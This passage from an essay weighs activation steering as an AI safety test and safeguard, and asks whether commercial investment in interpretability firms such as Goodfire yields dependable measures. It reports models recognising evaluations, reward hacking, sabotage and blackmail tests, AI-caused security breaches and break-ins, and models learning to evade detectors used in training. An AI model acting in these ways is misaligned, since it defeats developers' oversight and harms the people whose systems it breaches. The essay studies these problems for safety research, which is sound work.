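*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* gives more direct evidence that models can recover from steering. Researchers steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's request. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway through an answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the task while the steering was still on. It did so in 3.8% of cases, compared with under 1% for smaller models. Certain added instructions made such recoveries about four times as common. The rate is still low, but a model that learned to recover routinely would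 be harder to test.

A model that detects the steering could also treat it as good evidence of a test, since companies rarely steer their deployed models in this way. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, the study of grading vectors described earlier, reports as a low-confidence result that Qwen3.6-27B sometimes made surprisingly accurate guesses about the vector when asked what was being added to its activations. A model that can answer such a question wouldn't necessarily raise the subject during a blackmail test, but testers should check whether it does.

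Making the tests more realistic avoids this problem. UK AISI built a tool that simulates deployment for coding agents and used it to test whether several Claude models would sabotage safety research. A related case study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish its simulated sessions from real ones. But each new scenario takes work to make realistic, and the study still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Steering can help by showing which scenarios need that work most. If suppressing evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour a lot in one scenario, testers have a reason to rebuild that scenario first.

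### Why a test can be less reliable than a safeguard

A safeguard has to work nearly every time, while a test can be useful if it reveals a problem only occasionally. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage research, and steering exposes it in 5% of runs. In 100 independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A safeguard that prevented sabotage in only 5% of runs would be almost useless.

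Testers can also check what they find by reading the transcript, repeating the scenario with many placebos, and looking for the same behaviour without steering in a more realistic setting. If steering produced the behaviour artificially, the mistake wastes their time but doesn't harm customers. False alarms can still mislead an investigation, as the false confessions did in AuditBench.

Failing to find a problem is much harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden tendency, and that the steered tests would expose it half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

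(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the tests would expose it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. A developer who releases a model because steering exposed nothing therefore relies on the vector almost as much as on a safeguard. Opus 4.6's near-zero rates of blackmail and sabotage are encouraging, but results from the activation oracle suggest that the model often remained aware that it was being tested, even with the most effective vector.

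## Whether commercial investment produces dependable safety measures

Testers can already use steering to find possible problems to investigate, but a developer who relied on it as a safeguard would need to know how often it fails, and nobody has published a failure rate for a serious danger. Commercial investment might eventually pay for measuring one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a related hope when his company invested in Goodfire in 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, he calls interpretability, the study of how models work internally, "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. He describes this as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

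For commercial investment to produce dependable safety measures in this way, four premises have to hold:

1. Product steering and safety steering share tools.
2. Customers pay for those tools to be reliable.
3. Tools that are reliable on ordinary tasks are also reliable in rare situations where a failure would be very costly.
4. A direction found in one version of a model stays valid after further training.

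### The tools are shared, but mostly for reading

Product and safety work share tools. In September 2026, Goodfire built a detector for reward hacking with the same method of averaging differences that produced the formality vector. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes taking the direction from simple, artificial code examples. To check whether it represented cheating or some quirk of the code, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test, and another described a program that hid information inside an image for its own later use.

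Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs of three leading open models, depending on the model and benchmark. It reports that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed. A developer could use the probes to pause a training run or find tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire is still studying how well such steps would reduce reward hacking.

Money spent on finding directions helps safety, but here the direction only detects the behaviour. The AxBench results show that a direction that works well for detection can work poorly for steering.

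### What Goodfire's customers pay for

On April 17, 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Its main product was still Ember, but it had withdrawn Ember's public service by February 5, 2026, when it announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the platform that followed, a "model design environment" that customers can use mainly to train and monitor models or to extract scientific knowledge from them. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) gives an example of the scientific work. The start-up Prima Mente had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on fragment length,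 a diagnostic sign that existing research had not covered. A customer who wants a discovery like this doesn't need a steering vector that works every time.

Goodfire also halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in its training. Customers will pay for this reliability, but probably less for each further improvement. Suppose a company's model gives a million answers a year, 10% of them contain an invented fact, and each such answer costs the company $1. Halving the rate saves $50,000 a year. Reducing it to one in 10,000 answers takes about ten halvings, and the tenth saves only about $98 a year, so the company would sensibly stop long before that.

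Errors could do more harm to some customers than to others. Goodfire looks for partners building "high-stakes or frontier systems" and already works with the Mayo Clinic. A hospital might pay to halve the error rate several more times because a wrong answer could injure a patient. This is the strongest reason to expect the market to demand very reliable tools. But a hospital is mainly buying protection against honest mistakes, and a tool that prevents those could still fail against a model that hides what it is doing.

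### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

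The two companies did agree to work together. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

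Apollo Research's role is closer to an audit. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, publish reports, and be free to explain the limits of their access. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Critics think even the auditors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

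The talks are strong evidence that safety problems can create commercial demand. After its AI caused security breaches, OpenAI considered spending billions on a company that might help explain them. But the agreement covers explaining and correcting problems in training, and OpenAI hasn't announced that it will steer any model its customers use. The public may also learn little about how well the work succeeds, since the results will mainly go to the customer.

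### What a test without failures can show

Even a product with an excellent record may not be reliable enough for a serious danger. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

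After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures over ten million uses. The real number might be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show this.

Whether 10,000 failures matter depends on what goes wrong. The table compares a wrong tone with concealed sabotage, such as a coding agent planting a flaw in a company's security software. The costs are invented, and the table assumes that the problem would occur in every use without the safeguard.

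| | Wrong tone | Concealed sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failures in ten million uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of each failure | $1 | $1 million |
| Possible total cost | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Who notices | The reader, straight away | Perhaps nobody |

Whether users notice failures matters as much as the costs. If a steering vector produces the wrong tone 10,000 times and one reader in a hundred complains, the company gets 100 complaints and can fix the vector. Each sale therefore makes a tone product better tested. If a safeguard against concealed sabotage draws no complaints, it may be working perfectly, or nobody may have found the damage.

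Fortunately, a model would rarely attempt sabotage, even without the safeguard. If it would do so once in 100,000 uses, ten million uses would include about 100 attempts. With a 0.1% failure rate, there would be only about a 10% chance that the safeguard let any of them through. But the 3,000 trials would also have to be situations in which the model would otherwise attempt sabotage. A random sample of 3,000 ordinary uses would contain 0.03 attempts on average, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a clean result. Testers would have to stage the situations, and the model might recognise them as tests.

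The trials also need to be independent. If testers wrote 60 scenarios and ran 50 rewordings of each, they would have 3,000 trials. But if the scenario alone determined whether the safeguard failed, these would count as only 60, and the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to about 5%. An attacker can also raise the failure rate by searching for the one scenario that fails and using it repeatedly.

A test of 3,000 transcripts can easily miss rare failures, as Anthropic's search for real break-ins by its models shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside system. If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was one in 47,000, and a sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had a 94%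 chance of containing none.

The company later found a fourth incident in transcripts its first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. The wider search found no other incident as serious. An independent research group would struggle to search on this scale, so commercial resources do help find rare failures. But the filter looked for visible signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and concealed sabotage may leave no such sign.

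### Retraining, and keeping a check independent

A company that sells a steering vector also has to keep it working when the model changes. The honesty vector described earlier still worked after harmful fine-tuning, but the effects of individual features often changed during Claude Mythos Preview's training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes change over time as perhaps the most challenging problem for the company's methods. The parts of a model can change meaning during training, which leaves the tools for reading them out of date.

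A direction is least likely to last when training rewards the behaviour it is meant to suppress. McGrath's example is a model that trains on maths problems solved in the voice of a pirate, and learns both the maths and the voice. To estimate how much one such text affects each sparse autoencoder feature, Goodfire calculates

influence = mean over tokens [ a × (d·g) ]

Here a is the feature's activity, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how changing each number in the activation would affect the model's fit to the text.

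Suppose that at one token, g is (3, 2, 4), and the pirate feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an activity of 2. The dot product is 5, so the influence is 10. A developer could try to prevent the pirate voice by removing that direction from the gradient, which leaves

(3, 2, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0, 2, 0)

But if the middle number also has a slight effect on the voice, training can keep changing it until the model talks like a pirate anyway. McGrath reports that models do get around this kind of projection. Goodfire has other methods that have held up under training in its experiments so far. The premise may therefore hold for a direction that a company actively maintains, but it isn't safe to assume that it holds for one that a customer buys once and reuses.

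Using interpretability in training is a further problem because developers also want it as an independent check on the finished model. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, argue that optimising a model against an interpretability method eventually ruins the method. If training penalises "bad thoughts" that a detector finds, the model may learn to have them in a form the detector misses.

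The loss could be large. In the earlier example, a developer suspected with 20% probability that a model had a serious hidden tendency, and a clean result from a test that would expose it 95% of the time reduced this to about 1%. If training had taught the model to evade the test, so that it exposed the tendency only 20% of the time, a clean result would leave the probability at

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

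McGrath accepts that naive methods have this fault, but gives evidence that others may avoid it. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire trained a model with rewards from a probe that ran on a frozen copy of it. Because the probe never read the activations of the model being trained, that model could only improve its score by changing the text it wrote. After billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, although a model might still learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect using the frozen copy.

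McGrath also proposes using some interpretability methods only for training and others only for testing. The training methods have to use little compute, while a thorough test before release can be slow and use much more. However, he notes that methods that rely on the same assumptions about how models store information may miss the same problems.

Participants in the discussion disagree about whether Goodfire's approach escapes the objection. One points out that choosing which parts of the gradient to apply differs from punishing a model whenever a detector fires. Another replies that the training pressure then moves into the parts of the model nobody understands. A third argues that a reward connected to internal states can be stable, as human compassion seems to be, but thinks designing such rewards well would require a theory that doesn't exist yet.

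The objection is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify rejecting all such training. Goodfire's result shows that one check still worked under one kind of training pressure. Hallucinations are much easier to verify than concealed aims, so the result may not apply to those aims. McGrath calls the proposed solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them near the training of a frontier model. OpenAI could follow this advice by having an outside assessor keep at least one test that its training teams never use.

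### Whether risk reports count steering as a mitigation

Developers have begun to publish reports arguing that their models' risks are acceptable. These reports show which safeguards a company is willing to rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on automated monitoring, security for model weights, isolated environments for testing, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block actions. None of its section headings includes steering, so it is evidently not one of the main mitigations, although Anthropic had named it as an option for Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

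Steering may still support the report's argument indirectly. Anthropic cites its alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and it has used steering in such assessments since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outside reviewers were not convinced that even the main safeguards justified the report's conclusion. In October, METR, a research group that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought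 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the section on automated AI research and drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If limited ability is the main reason to consider a model safe, more capable models will need better safeguards, and steering could become one of them.

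Steering wouldn't need to be perfect to be useful. Suppose monitoring misses 1% of sabotage attempts and steering fails to prevent 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of attempts succeed unnoticed. But if every attempt that the monitor misses also gets past the steering, the figure stays at 1%. Monitoring and steering are especially likely to fail together when they use the same direction in the model's activations. A risk report that counted steering as a safeguard would therefore have to show how it performs on the cases that other safeguards miss. It would also have to give the exact steering strength, the number of independent trials, and any changes in refusals.

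A safeguard also has to be running to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons, first deployed in May 2025, did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. A steering vector that performs very well in tests could also fail because it was not applied.

### What public money should buy

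If companies don't have enough reason to measure rare failures, governments or charities could pay for it. They could fund comparisons with many placebo vectors, trials large enough to put an upper bound on the failure rate, and repeats of company experiments on open-weight models. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's work on GLM-5 found that a vector about bookshelves changed blackmail rates. Every developer benefits from knowing this, but a company selling steering has little reason to publicise it.

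Open models let outsiders examine how a model was trained as well as the finished product. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, described how Goodfire used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Researchers could use the same material to check whether a safety vector still works after each stage of training. With a closed model, they would need the developer's permission, and the developer could limit what they published.

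There is a reasonable case against spending public money this way, because AI companies can afford the tests themselves. Comparing one vector with 19 placebos, at 3,000 trials each, takes 60,000 runs. At $1 per run, the test would cost $60,000. If each run were a long coding session costing $50, it would cost $3 million, or 2% of what Goodfire raised in February 2026. A government could instead require companies to pay for independent tests before they count steering as a safeguard.

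Results from open models may also be weak evidence about the strongest closed models, and they may be out of date by publication. Some of the research could help people remove safeguards, as work on the refusal direction has. Since companies already rely on monitoring, money spent on finding its gaps may prevent more harm than the same amount spent on steering.

Optimists might prefer to fund the underlying science. In Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho argues that researchers can learn to build models intentionally, and that the open question is whether they will do so before superintelligent models are widely used. If he is right, better tools could make many of today's tests unnecessary. But Goodfire has raised $200 million in these two rounds to build such tools, while nobody has an obvious commercial reason to publish the tools' failures.

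The best use of a limited public budget is probably to build realistic test scenarios and pay independent groups to run them. Building good scenarios takes the most time, and a company would find it hard to profit from sharing them. Researchers can use the same scenarios to test steering, prompts, monitors and further training, so the money would not be wasted if steering turned out to be the wrong method. Companies could pay for the runs on their own closed models, as long as the testers chose the scenarios and could publish the results. Some scenarios should stay private, because developers might otherwise train their models to pass them.
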